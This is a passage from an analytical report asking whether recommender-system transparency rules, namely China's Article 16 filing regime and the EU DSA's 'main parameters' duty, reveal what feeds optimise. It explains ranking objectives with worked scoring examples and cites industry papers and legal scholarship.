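# Do transparency disclosures reveal what recommender systems optimise, and do they change what platforms do?

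## How a feed is ranked and what its objective is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video in an app or the products on a shop's front page. Large platforms run separate systems for the main feed, suggested accounts, notifications and advertising. Lawmakers have begun to require public explanations of these systems. China's Algorithm Provisions, in force since 1 March 2022, require services to publish an account of their recommendation algorithms "in an appropriate manner". The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), also of 2022, requires online platforms to state the "main parameters" of their systems, meaning the most significant criteria that determine what the system suggests, and the reasons for their relative importance. A feed has several objectives. Whether these disclosures reveal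 what a system optimises, and whether they change what platforms do, therefore depends on what it means for a feed to have an objective.

### From a pool of posts to one screen

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that many large platforms share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast and fairly crude search called candidate generation cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand. A ranking stage then scores each candidate. Finally, a re-ranking stage compares the highest-scoring candidates with one another and reorders them, for instance so that one author or topic does not fill the screen.

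*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes how LinkedIn ranks its feed. The system typically scores 512 candidate posts per request. The model uses up to 1,000 posts that the member has recently seen, and what the member did on each, to estimate the chance of each possible action on each candidate. These actions include a "long dwell", which means staying on a post beyond a time threshold that varies by post type, and a "contribution", which means a like, comment or share. The system combines the estimates using weights, sorts the posts by the result and then applies business rules to the sorted list.

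The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains why a company interested in revenue has its software predict likes. The company may want advertising income or users who keep coming back, but nobody can measure how showing one post to one person affects either. Clicks, likes and viewing time can be measured immediately for every post, so engineers use these signals, known collectively as engagement, as a stand-in for what the company wants.

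### The scoring formula

The usual way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum:

score of an item = (predicted action 1 × weight 1) + (predicted action 2 × weight 2) + …

The prediction for an action can be a probability, such as a 5% chance of a like, or an expected quantity, such as 40 seconds of viewing. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, gives this formula for Instagram's feed and calls it a value model.

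Real systems are more complicated than the formula. Instagram also multiplies some groups of terms together, and it uses one value model to fill the top of a session and another to order the bulk of the feed. On some platforms, a neural network produces the score directly. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers on these platforms assign values to past likes, follows and other actions when they label the training data, so the labels reflect the judgement about what counts, rather than the formula. The final order can also depend on a later stage. On Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users, the re-ranking system described in *SWIM* (2026) builds about 70 different lists from 60 candidates, and a separate model picks the best one. An accurate account of the main ranking formula could still leave out this last stage.

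### Four levels of objective

People who ask what a feed "optimises for" may have any of four things in mind.

The most concrete sense of a feed's objective is the prediction target, the user action that engineers train a model to predict. Instagram's targets include spending more than ten seconds on a post, tapping "See more" to ask for similar posts, and sharing the post outside the app.

A feed's scoring weights set how much each predicted action, such as a like or a comment, counts. Instagram's engineers search for weights by trying different settings on live traffic, using a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation to choose which settings to try next. They judge the results against a few "north-star metrics". Outsiders seldom see the scoring formulas of large platforms; X's released code and a leaked TikTok document are exceptions.

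The launch metric is the measurement a company uses to decide whether to keep a change. The company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. When LinkedIn tested its new ranking model this way, members spent 2.10% more time and gave 3.52% more likes, comments and reshares than with the old one. The new model now serves most of the feed's traffic. Kuaishou's engineers reported gains of 0.351% in time spent in the app and 0.048% in seven-day retention.

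A platform can use different launch metrics for different changes. Chen and colleagues write that Instagram approves each new term in the ranking formula on the metric the term was built to move. For several terms, that metric was sessions, the number of separate visits. Instagram launched a term based on the "See more" prediction because it raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, even though it cut time spent in the feed by 0.118%. It would therefore be wrong to say that this change simply maximised time spent, though that description is roughly right for some others.

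The top-level objective is the business goal, which is what the company ultimately wants. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants all agreed that platforms care most about long-term business outcomes and that ordinary experiments, which last three days to three months, are too short to observe them. The launch metric is therefore, in effect, a forecast of the business goal.

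Short-term test results usually seem to predict long-term results fairly well. In 200 Netflix tests that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Unfortunately, the exceptions cluster around content quality, the subject of much of the public argument about feeds. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A team that looked only at the one-month result would have concluded that the quality terms reduced activity.

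Pinterest's engineers rely on a measure called "Successful Sessions", which *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) justifies by its correlation with weekly active users and with active days over two weeks. This is weaker support than it looks because, as the workshop participants warned, people with more free time will both use a platform more today and return more often later, however the feed is ranked.

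The business goal is also the level with the widest range of possible answers. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, a study of the EU's Digital Markets Act, sort platform objectives into sixteen categories. One is a benchmark, independent advice to the user. The other fifteen are objectives that may pull recommendations away from it, and they fall into three groups:

- direct commercial and data objectives, such as selling sponsored recommendations, creating space for advertisements or learning users' preferences
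- indirect and strategic objectives, such as keeping users engaged or deepening their dependence on the company's other services
- objectives to do with influence, welfare and integrity, such as political persuasion, the public interest or safety

Franck and Peitz describe an "inferential gap" between the design of a recommender and the objective behind it. For example, a company could give viewing time more weight because it wants more advertising space or because it wants users to come back. Even a full list of weights would not show which of these was the reason.

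### One true sentence, two different feeds

An invented example shows how much a system can change while its disclosure stays the same. Suppose the system predicts likes and seconds of viewing for two candidate videos. Video A is short but earns more likes than video B, which people watch for longer.

| | Chance of a like | Expected seconds | Score at 100 per like and 0.2 per second | Score at 20 per like and 0.5 per second |
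|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.20 | 10 | 20 + 2 = **22** | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Video B | 0.05 | 40 | 5 + 8 = 13 | 1 + 20 = **21** |

A wins by 22 to 13 with the like-heavy weights, and B wins by 21 to 9 with the time-heavy weights. The predictions, users and videos are the same in both cases. The statement "we consider likes and watch time" is true of both systems, so a platform could switch from one to the other without changing it.

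A disclosure such as "We predict how long you will spend on a post" can describe feeds that rank posts differently. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of using the same prediction of viewing time. One used the prediction unchanged, and the other gave extra credit to a post when its predicted time was higher than that post's own average. Compared with a feed that used neither, the first version reduced the number of posts people saw by 0.103%, while the second raised it by 0.773%, with a shift towards shorter and non-video posts.

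Instagram's ranking already included the predicted chance that a viewer would share a post outside the app. In the same experiments, the engineers added a second term comparing that chance with the viewer's usual rate, and such shares rose by 21% relative to the version with the prediction alone. The feed's effect on behaviour changed a good deal even though the prediction target stayed the same.

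### What a ranking of the factors would add

Platforms could publish the factors in order of importance, as the DSA's reference to "relative importance" suggests. Whether this helps depends on how they measure importance.

Sorting signals by weight would put likes first in both example systems, even though watch time decides the outcome in one of them. Likes have the larger weight in both (100 against 0.2, then 20 against 0.5) only because the chance of a like is a small fraction, while watch time runs to tens of seconds.

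A better measure is each factor's effect on the order. Under the like-heavy weights, likes give A a 15-point advantage and viewing time gives B a 6-point advantage. Under the time-heavy weights, those advantages are 3 and 15 points. A list of factors ranked by these figures would reverse when the weights changed, and a reader who compared the old and new lists would notice. Platforms can calculate such effects. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Influence Share, which the shopping platform Shopee uses to divide responsibility for a ranking among its factors, with the shares adding up to 100%.

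Even a well-made list would leave out a lot. Suppose the example also includes a video C, with a 0.10 chance of a like and 40 expected seconds. With weights of 100 per like and 0.2 per second, the order is A (22), C (18), B (13). Doubling the weight on seconds to 0.4 changes the order to C (26), A (24), B (21). Likes still account for more of the point differences between the videos, 30 points against 24 when summed over all three pairs. "Likes first, watch time second" is therefore true both before and after the change, although the user now sees a different video first.

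Looking at the feed is also an incomplete check. Video A ranks above video B whenever the weight on a like is more than 200 times the weight on a second. The ratio could fall from 500 to 201, and someone who compared only those two videos would see no difference. Cheng and colleagues compare this to a point moving about in a room. The scores change continuously, but the order changes only when the point passes through a wall into the next room.

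Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms report which quarter of the range each weight falls in, as a compromise between a ranked list and the raw numbers. They suggest this partly because the raw numbers are hard to interpret and partly because companies may claim them as trade secrets. The reports would show large changes in a weight, but not changes that stay within a quarter. Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge the teams that build the recommender, which no list of factors covers. They concede that a company could publish one set of metrics and use another internally, so they want an independent auditor to check.

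Disclosures can also go out of date quickly. Instagram can add a term to its ranking formula through a configuration change that goes live within hours, and can remove it just as quickly. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, although most of these presumably have nothing to do with the objective. Shopee has handed the tuning to an AI agent, which tries 5,000 settings in each cycle of about four hours. People still choose what the agent should increase and what losses it must avoid, and they revise those choices infrequently. A published list of weights for such a system could be out of date within hours, while a statement of its goals and limits would stay accurate for much longer.

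### Judging a disclosure

It therefore matters which of the four levels a published description reveals and whether readers could detect a change in the objective by comparing successive versions.

The statement "We consider likes and watch time" identifies two prediction targets but not their weights or any higher-level objective, so it would read the same if the weights shifted from favouring likes to favouring watch time. "We want to show you content you value" at best describes a business goal, and it is compatible with any weights. A dated table of weights would show how the scoring stage combines its predictions and make changes to the weights visible, but it would leave the launch metric unknown. Checking whether any of these descriptions is accurate takes evidence from outside the text. A revised description doesn't prove that the system has changed, since a company can rewrite its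 explanation without changing the formula.

A platform under a new disclosure duty can change any of three things: its reporting, by publishing a new page or more detailed figures; its content removal, meaning which posts it takes down; or its ranking conduct, meaning what it sets the recommender to reward. Evidence about one is poor evidence about the others, because a platform might double its removals and report them accurately without changing its scoring weights.

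A platform demotes a post when it leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people. The Knight First Amendment Institute observes that demotion blurs the line between moderation and recommendation. In the institute's simulation, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post in their feed hardly affected the post's reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. This report treats demotion as part of ranking, whatever the motive, because it works by changing the order of the feed. On Instagram, some demotions are negative terms in the scoring formula, and a count of removed posts in a transparency report would not show that the platform had added or dropped them.

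## How China's duty to disclose "in an appropriate manner" is interpreted

Article 16 of China's Algorithm Provisions requires companies to notify users that a service uses algorithmic recommendation, and to publish the service's basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms. The DSA's duty to state the main parameters does not mention purpose, so the Chinese wording comes closer to requiring companies to disclose what a system optimises. But the wording is also loose enough to allow vague descriptions, and in practice the regulator has accepted and published some whose stated purpose would fit almost any feed.

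### The wording of Article 16

The sentence contains two duties with different standards. A company must notify users 以显著方式. Stanford University's DigiChina project translates this as "in a clear manner" in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). "Conspicuous" is closer, because the Chinese word describes something that stands out, while a clear notice can still be several menus deep.

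The company must publish the description itself 以适当方式, which DigiChina translates as "in a suitable manner". "Appropriate" is an equally good translation, and the choice makes little difference because both words leave open who judges and by what test.

The Provisions list a few things that must be published but don't define any of them, so the readings in the right-hand column below are plausible but not official.

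| Phrase | Meaning | What a company might have to tell |
|---|---|---|
| 基本原理 | basic principles | that the system predicts users' interests from their past behaviour |
| 目的意图 | purposes and intentions | anything from the function of the service to the metric its engineers try to raise |
| 主要运行机制 | main operating mechanisms | the stages of ranking, the prediction targets, perhaps the scoring weights |
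| 等 | "etc." | further matters of the same kind |

Grammatically, "appropriate" describes how a company publishes its explanation. On a strict reading, the company may choose the place, format and style, but it may not omit the purpose by claiming that disclosing it would be inappropriate. Only the words "basic" and "main" limit the content, and neither modifies "purpose".

Two other articles support different readings of Article 16. Article 12 encourages providers to make their rules for search, ranking, selection and display more transparent, but the Provisions attach no penalty to it. If Article 16 obliged companies to explain their ranking rules in detail, Article 12 would add little, which suggests that the compulsory disclosure is meant to be fairly shallow. A lawyer arguing for fuller disclosure would probably start with Article 7, which obliges providers to draw up and publish rules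 relating to their recommendation services. A breach of Article 7 carries the same penalties as a breach of Article 16.

The first half of the sentence looks easier to apply, but it raised doubts immediately. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a 2022 Chinese commentary translated by the American think tank CSIS, questions whether the big apps were informing users conspicuously. It was written by an IT professional who, even when looking for the option to turn off recommendations, needed a fair amount of time to find it in several of them.

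### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft for comment in August 2021. In DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), the disclosure duty is Article 14. Its wording is almost the same as that of the present duty, except that it required companies to publish their "operating mechanisms" (运行机制) rather than their "main" (主要) operating mechanisms.

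The word "main" matters for a system with several stages. Under the draft, a company that re-ranked posts at a late stage would have struggled to argue that this step was not an operating mechanism, but under the final text it can argue that the step is not a main one. A step that seems secondary can still have a large effect. Kuaishou's last stage, for example, picks one list out of about 70.

Other changes also favoured companies. The draft required them to make their ranking rules more transparent, while the final Article 12 only encourages this. Under the draft, users who believed an algorithm had seriously affected their interests had a right to demand an explanation and a remedy. The final version drops that right and instead requires the provider to explain and bear liability "according to the law". It also gives companies ten working days, rather than five, to report changes to the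 information they have filed with the regulator.

In *算法透明层次论* ("The Layers of Algorithmic Transparency"), the legal scholar An Jincheng (安, 2023) reads the change to Article 12 as a sign that the drafters had doubts about making transparency compulsory. CAC-led guidance from September 2021 had still said that algorithms should be transparent. But the maximum fine for breaching the disclosure duty more than tripled, so the revision as a whole was not simply a retreat.

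### What "purpose" could mean

The phrase 目的意图 joins the ordinary words for "aim" and "intention", and DigiChina translates it as "purposes and motives". Chinese engineers use a different noun in 目标函数 (objective function), their term for the quantity that training increases or reduces. The drafters' decision not to use the engineers' term is weak evidence that they meant something different, because people who write rules for the general public often avoid jargon.

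There are at least three ways to read the phrase:

- the function of the service, such as finding restaurants or showing videos
- the benefit the company says it wants users to have
- the result the company actually tries to increase, such as viewing time or return visits

Only the last of these would reveal an objective such as a launch metric or a business goal. There are some reasons to interpret the duty this way. Users of a map app already know that it shows them places, so a duty to publish purposes would add very little if a statement of function were enough. The word "intention" also seems to refer to what the company wants to achieve. And Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Outsiders could more easily judge whether a model does this if they knew what the company was trying to increase.

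But Article 8 also gives companies a strong reason to avoid the third reading. When the draft appeared, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), described the recommender of the video app Douyin as optimised to keep people on the app, and wondered how that fitted with a ban on addicting them. She was describing it as an outsider and offered no internal evidence. Even so, a platform that gave "more time in the app" as its purpose would be giving the regulator evidence for a case under Article 8.

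Platforms follow the safer readings in their published statements. The map and navigation app Amap (高德) has a page listing each algorithm's filing number and, in a separate field, its purpose. For personalised recommendations, the whole purpose entry is 向用户展示地图兴趣点, "show users points of interest on the map". This describes the service's function rather than an objective at any of the four levels. Amap could rank restaurants by distance, advertising income or expected clicks without changing the entry.

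Douyin's 2022 filing is longer. In the translation in the newsletter Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, the filing says the system adjusts its results "to better provide users with high-quality content", which describes a benefit to users. The filing is more informative about prediction. It says the model estimates how likely a user is to interact with an item, mainly from past clicks, viewing duration, likes, comments, shares and dislikes. It also says that each round of recommendations includes some categories the user has seldom watched, plus a random item, to avoid an "information cocoon", the Chinese term for a feed that only repeats a user's existing interests.

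Douyin's filing describes roughly what the system predicts and discloses that Douyin deliberately adds some variety. It omits the weights, the amount of variety, and the result Douyin uses to decide whether to keep a change. Every sentence in the filing would have remained true if Douyin had doubled the weight on viewing time the next day.

### Who decides what is appropriate

Article 34 formally makes the CAC responsible for interpreting the Provisions, together with the three bodies that co-issued them: the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The draft had no such clause and gave supervision to the cyberspace authorities alone.

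In practice, companies mostly decide what manner of disclosure is appropriate, through the filing system. Article 24 applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the capability for "social mobilization". The Provisions do not explain these terms, but an earlier rule on security assessments covers forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming, so most large social platforms qualify. Within ten working days of launching, such a service must file its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and other details, including 拟公示内容, the content it intends to make public. The company therefore writes the public description, and the regulator sees it in the filing.

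At this point, the regulator checks whether the materials are complete, and no article requires officials to refuse a description because it is vague. If the materials are complete, Article 25 requires the regulator to accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the filing. The company must then show the number in its app with a link to the published information.

Chinese lawyers disagree about what acceptance of a filing means. Some regard filing as a kind of licence, some as an official confirmation, and others as a mere notification or a factual step with no direct legal effect. Liu Tianlong (刘, 2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the difficulties of the filing duty, takes the last view, partly because officials check the form of a filing but not its substance. If Liu is right, a filing number shows that a company handed in a full set of documents,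 not that the CAC considers the public text good enough for Article 16. Amap's one-line purpose is therefore better evidence of what companies can get away with than of what the law means.

The rules on updates and false statements favour vague descriptions. A company must report a change in its filed information within ten working days, but a description that omits weights and metrics stays correct when they change, so the company doesn't have to report those changes. Article 33 lets the authorities cancel a filing that a company obtained by hiding relevant circumstances or supplying false materials, and fine the company in grave cases. A precise statement is much easier to prove false than one like "We provide high-quality content".

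Article 29 forbids officials and others who take part in assessments and inspections from revealing the commercial secrets they learn there. The filing system is built for companies to tell the regulator more than they tell the public, and Article 29 makes it safer for them to do so. But it doesn't give companies permission to leave commercial secrets out of their public descriptions.

Article 31 sets the penalties where no higher law already covers the breach. The authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the breach by a deadline. They fine the company only if it refuses or the circumstances are serious. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). The draft had capped them at 30,000 yuan. In his comments on the draft, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University explained that the fines were low because Chinese law had, since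 1996, barred ministries from setting fines above that cap for business-related breaches of their own rules. He expected the amounts to rise after a recent reform.

Even the higher maximum fine is trivial for a company of Douyin's size. But under the same article, the authorities also order a temporary suspension of "information updates" along with the fine. For a news or video app, a few days without new content would cost far more. A company risks this only if it defies an order to correct its text, and it can easily comply by correcting a paragraph.

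### What the registry publishes and what it keeps

The CAC released the first thirty filings in August 2022, including some for algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns Douyin. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment examined the filings and the registry's user manual. They report that a public filing was usually one page with six short answers, and that the descriptions were "almost completely devoid of meaningful detail".

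Sheehan and Du's example is the list of trending searches on Weibo, a microblogging platform. According to the filing, Weibo adds together a topic's search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". This resembles the scoring formulas that engineers use, but the filing omits how Weibo measures each kind of popularity and where the coefficient comes from. Weibo could start counting one search by a new user as ten, and the published formula would still hold. Sheehan and Du remark that an observer who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed the formula.

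The regulator receives more than this. Judging by the manual, companies upload a security self-assessment and state whether the system uses biometric or identity information. There are also pages headed "algorithm strategy" and "algorithm risk and prevention mechanism", though the manual does not show what companies enter there. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies hand over their code.

Accounts conflict on whether companies must name each training dataset. Sheehan and Du treat this as a requirement. Pekingnology, which went through the same manual field by field, reports that the whole section on training data is optional. An Jincheng logged in to the live system and found that the details of the model and its training data were marked 选填 ("optional") and that leaving them out did not affect the filing. An's evidence is the most direct of the three, so the regulator may hold less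 information than the early reports suggested.

The manual shows no field for scoring weights or launch metrics. The algorithm description is limited to 200 characters, and companies choose the application scenario from a menu. The objective could appear in the self-assessment, which can be up to 20 megabytes, or on the unseen "strategy" page. The CAC can also ask for more than a company files, because Article 28 obliges companies to provide technical support and data for inspections.

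It is less clear whether officials could use the information. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their system to CAC officials. They still see the registry as a foundation, because the regulator can learn from it which algorithms exist and where to ask further questions. In *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary published in March 2022, the CAC similarly describes filing as a way to collect information, inform the public and encourage companies to govern themselves, but concedes that the system needs further refinement.

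The public therefore gets a summary, while the state can obtain the rest. Sheehan and Du point out that, under the registry system, the government defines what counts as a risk and does not invite citizens to evaluate the algorithms for themselves. A public page with little detail is less of a failure here than it would be in a system that relied on users, journalists and researchers to hold platforms to account.

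### The dispute among Chinese scholars

Much of the Chinese debate is about how much detail companies must disclose, which the word "appropriate" does not settle. The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (赵, 2025) argues in a newspaper column that companies should explain the basic rules of the service and how it affects users, but need not reveal trade secrets or core technical details. Zhao compares users to car buyers, who do not need to know how to build the engine but are entitled to know the car's safety performance and fuel consumption. Zhao also argues that too much information would defeat the purpose of disclosure, because the public could no longer work out what the algorithm means for them.

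Fuel consumption is a good comparison, and matching it would require companies to disclose more than they do now. Buyers can compare fuel consumption between models and testers can check it, but neither is possible with "high-quality content". Zhao also blames the pursuit of viewing time for the spread of inflammatory posts, so a user who wanted to know how a feed affects them would presumably want to know whether it is designed to increase viewing time.

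Trade secrecy also probably doesn't justify withholding the name of a launch metric. Scoring weights are plausibly secret, since competitors could copy them and creators could exploit them, but the name of a metric reveals far less. Kuaishou's engineers have published the effects of a ranking change on time spent in the app and on seven-day retention. A company that discloses in a research paper which results it measures can also disclose them to its users.

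Liu objects that companies decide for themselves what to reveal. The Provisions do not list the information that must be public, so the published filings contain little and are hard to use. Liu proposes grading the duty by the algorithm's risk and drawing up a list of exemptions covering state secrets, trade secrets and personal privacy. Companies would then at least have to say which exemption they relied on. But because the list would include trade secrets, the dispute over what counts as one would remain largely the same.

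An Jincheng sorts transparency duties by how strictly the law should enforce them, rejecting a single standard for all of them. In An's view, telling people that an algorithm is in use, the first half of Article 16, should be a rigid duty because it needs no technical judgement and everyone can comply. An considers the present fines too low for this duty and would add product liability, with punitive damages for companies that knowingly conceal a defect. An would make publishing source code voluntary, but companies that decline should give their reasons.

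An places filing, impact assessment and audits between these. Through them, companies disclose an algorithm's principles, intentions and effects to regulators, auditors and, where suitable, the public. An thinks the procedure should be strict and the content flexible, because models differ too much for one list to fit all of them. The second half of Article 16 seems to belong in this group. For An, such disclosures include the intention behind the model, along with its logic, initial parameters and evaluation. That is closer to the third reading of "purpose" than anything in the filings of Amap or Douyin, although An would let companies and assessors judge how much of it a particular case requires.

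Shen Weiwei (沈, 2019), in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of the Algorithmic Transparency Principle"), doubts that transparency deserves its central place. The article predates the Provisions and criticises a more demanding form of transparency, in which source code, inputs and outputs are disclosed in advance. Shen argues that such disclosure often conflicts with national security, public order or private rights. Google once published the criteria behind its search ranking, and had to become more secretive after low-quality sites exploited them. Shen also argues that disclosure often fails to produce understanding, because most readers cannot follow code, complex systems interact unpredictably, a learning system keeps changing after it has been described, and a company can bury the important facts under irrelevant ones.

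Most of these objections apply less to Article 16. People can understand a plain-language statement of purpose without reading code, and it stays accurate for longer than a list of weights. Disclosing a goal might encourage some gaming, since creators who knew that a feed rewarded viewing time would make videos to increase it, but many already try to guess what the feed rewards.

One of Shen's objections does apply to Article 16. Even when a company is fully open about its rule, the people affected cannot tell whether it used that rule in their case. A short text about principles and purposes is even harder to check than code. Shen concludes that regulators should mainly hold companies responsible for results and use transparency to support this.

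An replies that this treats transparency only as a tool, which the law can replace whenever it finds a better one. An argues that openness also has value in itself, because it lets people make informed choices and puts those who control algorithms under public scrutiny. An cites the delivery platform Meituan, which disclosed and improved its delivery-time algorithm to protect its image after the press reported on the pressure on couriers. The case supports the idea that exposure can change what a company does, but that exposure came from journalists who reported specific facts about harm. A registry page of six short answers gives the public nothing comparable to react to.

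Algorithm disclosure has also come before the courts, though not under Article 16. An mentions a lawyer in Nanjing who sued the shopping platform Pinduoduo to make it disclose the algorithm behind a promotion in which users recruit friends to lower a price. The first-instance proceedings took place on 17 January 2022, six weeks before the Provisions came into force.

### The Beijing order of August 2025

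In August 2025, Beijing's municipal internet regulator ordered the major platforms it supervises to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reports that the first batch included Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and the ride-hailing service Didi. The regulator gathered the disclosures in a dedicated section of its official account on WeChat, China's main messaging app.

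The three items are those of Article 16, and "objectives" is most likely a translation of the same 目的意图 that DigiChina renders as "purposes and motives". MLex mentions no requirement to give weights or metrics, though an English reader could easily take the order as a demand to disclose the objective being optimised. The order clearly adds a shared place for the descriptions. Users can now find those of several platforms together in an app they already have, which makes them easier to compare.

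The regulator issued this order nearly three and a half years after Article 16 took effect, when several of these companies had long had descriptions in the national registry. It apparently did not think a registry entry settled whether a company had published "in an appropriate manner". But the order comes from a local authority, and Article 34 reserves interpretation of the Provisions to the four national bodies. The order therefore applies to some of the country's largest platforms but does not settle what the phrase means elsewhere.

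The order also came during a wider effort to change how platforms behave. The CAC had run a campaign in 2022 to put the Provisions into effect (DigiChina, *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action*, 2022). In November 2024 the four national bodies announced another (TechNode, *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms*, 2024). That campaign's targets included repetitive recommendations that create information cocoons, the manipulation of trending topics, and price discrimination against regular customers.

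Like many of the Provisions, these campaigns address conduct directly. Article 11, for instance, requires platforms to display content that reflects "mainstream value orientations" prominently on front pages and in trending lists. A Chinese platform that changes its ranking soon after publishing a description may therefore be obeying an instruction about ranking, so the timing alone cannot show that publication caused the change.

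The industry has begun to produce more detailed norms. In November 2025 the Internet Society of China (中国互联网协会) issued *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范*, a management specification for platform companies' recommendation algorithms, which took effect that December. It is a group standard, which Chinese companies adopt voluntarily. Regulators could use it as a benchmark for what is "appropriate", but it cannot bind them or the companies to a particular reading of Article 16.

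## How "main parameters" and similar duties are interpreted in Europe and the United States

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems. Unlike China's rules, the Act does not require companies to publish a recommender's purpose. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the "main parameters" include what the system optimises, but the better reading is probably that they do, at least in part. In practice, platforms have largely chosen their own definitions of the term, and auditors have worked with those definitions.

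### The wording of Article 27

Prighter's *Recommender system transparency* reproduces Article 27 in full. A platform must set out the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language", along with any options users have to change them. The parameters must explain why the system suggests certain information to a user, and include at least the criteria that are "most significant" in determining the suggestions and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". If the platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the interface where the ordering happens.

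Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, explain that the rules for online platforms, including this duty, apply to services offered in the EU wherever the company is based, with an exception for micro and small enterprises. The rules protect business users as well as consumers. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the law calls very large online platforms, must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. They must also pay an outside firm to audit their compliance every year.

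The article does not define "parameter" or give a test for "most significant". It requires platforms to give the reasons for the parameters' relative importance but does not expressly require them to disclose the relative importance itself. It is hard to explain why one factor counts for more than another without revealing that it does, but a platform could try with a statement such as "We give more importance to signals that better predict what you will enjoy". This is phrased as a reason, but it would be true of both feeds in the earlier two-video example.

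Because disclosures must be in plain language, companies cannot publish only a formula or a file of code. They can state an objective in plain language, for example "We try to increase the time you spend in the app". The requirement therefore does not justify leaving the objective out, though companies may be tempted to cite it as a reason for omitting detail.

### Whether the main parameters include the objective

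On the narrow reading, a parameter is an input to the system. The law firm Freshfields seems to take this view in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*. It lists watch history, time spent, geographical location and user ratings as examples of parameters, and notes that platforms need not provide information on every parameter they use. Most of these are clearly inputs, but "time spent" could mean either the time a user has spent on similar posts or the time the company wants the user to spend in future.

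The best argument for the narrow reading comes from the drafting history. The European Parliament (2022) adopted amendments in January of that year which listed four things that platforms would have to disclose:

- the most significant criteria
- the relative importance of the parameters
- "what objectives the relevant system has been optimised for"
- the role of users' behaviour, where this applied

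The final Article 27 omits the objectives. A platform's lawyer would argue that legislators considered this very requirement and decided against it.

That argument is serious but not conclusive. The final text also replaced Parliament's "relative importance" with "the reasons for the relative importance", which is in one way more demanding. The negotiators may have thought that reasons would cover objectives, or they may have just traded one phrase for another. Parliament's list was also subject to the rules on trade secrets, a limit that Article 27 does not contain. The drafting history is good evidence that a company need not publish its objective as a separate item, but weaker evidence that it may leave the objective out when that is the true reason for a parameter's importance.

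The broad reading starts from the word "reasons". Suppose a video app gives a lot of weight to predicted viewing time because its engineers found in tests that this increased return visits. The reason for the weight is then a gain in a launch metric. Large companies often have this information on file, as Instagram's engineers did for their "See more" term, and could give the public such a reason in one sentence.

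The explanation a company has to give depends on whether the parameter is an input or a predicted action. A company can explain the importance of an input such as watch history statistically, by saying that past viewing predicts future viewing better than, say, age does. This could be true and complete without mentioning what the company does with the prediction. If the parameter is predicted viewing time, a statistical explanation no longer works, because the company has to explain why it rewards posts that people will watch for a long time. An honest answer would have to mention something the company wants.

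Article 27 favours the second approach, because the parameters must explain why the user sees certain information. A list of inputs can explain why the feed contains cooking videos rather than football, but not why it ranks a long cooking video the user will probably finish above a short one the user would be more likely to "like". That ranking depends on the weight the system gives to each outcome.

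Even the broad reading would not oblige a platform to publish its scoring weights, and it does not establish how far a platform must trace its reasons. A company might say that it rewards viewing time because this increases return visits, but it presumably wants return visits for a further reason, such as advertising income. It might also stop earlier in this chain of reasons, at "because people find these posts more relevant". The law's preamble gives some support for such an answer, since *DSA Recital 70* describes platforms as prioritising information "to facilitate and optimise access to information" for their users. A company could repeat this wording as its purpose and tell its users almost nothing.

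### The older duty on marketplaces and search engines

Legislators had already used much of this wording in the 2019 Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, which protects businesses that depend on online marketplaces, app stores, booking sites and search engines. Article 5 requires marketplaces and similar services to describe the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines must describe the main parameters and state how important each is relative to the others.

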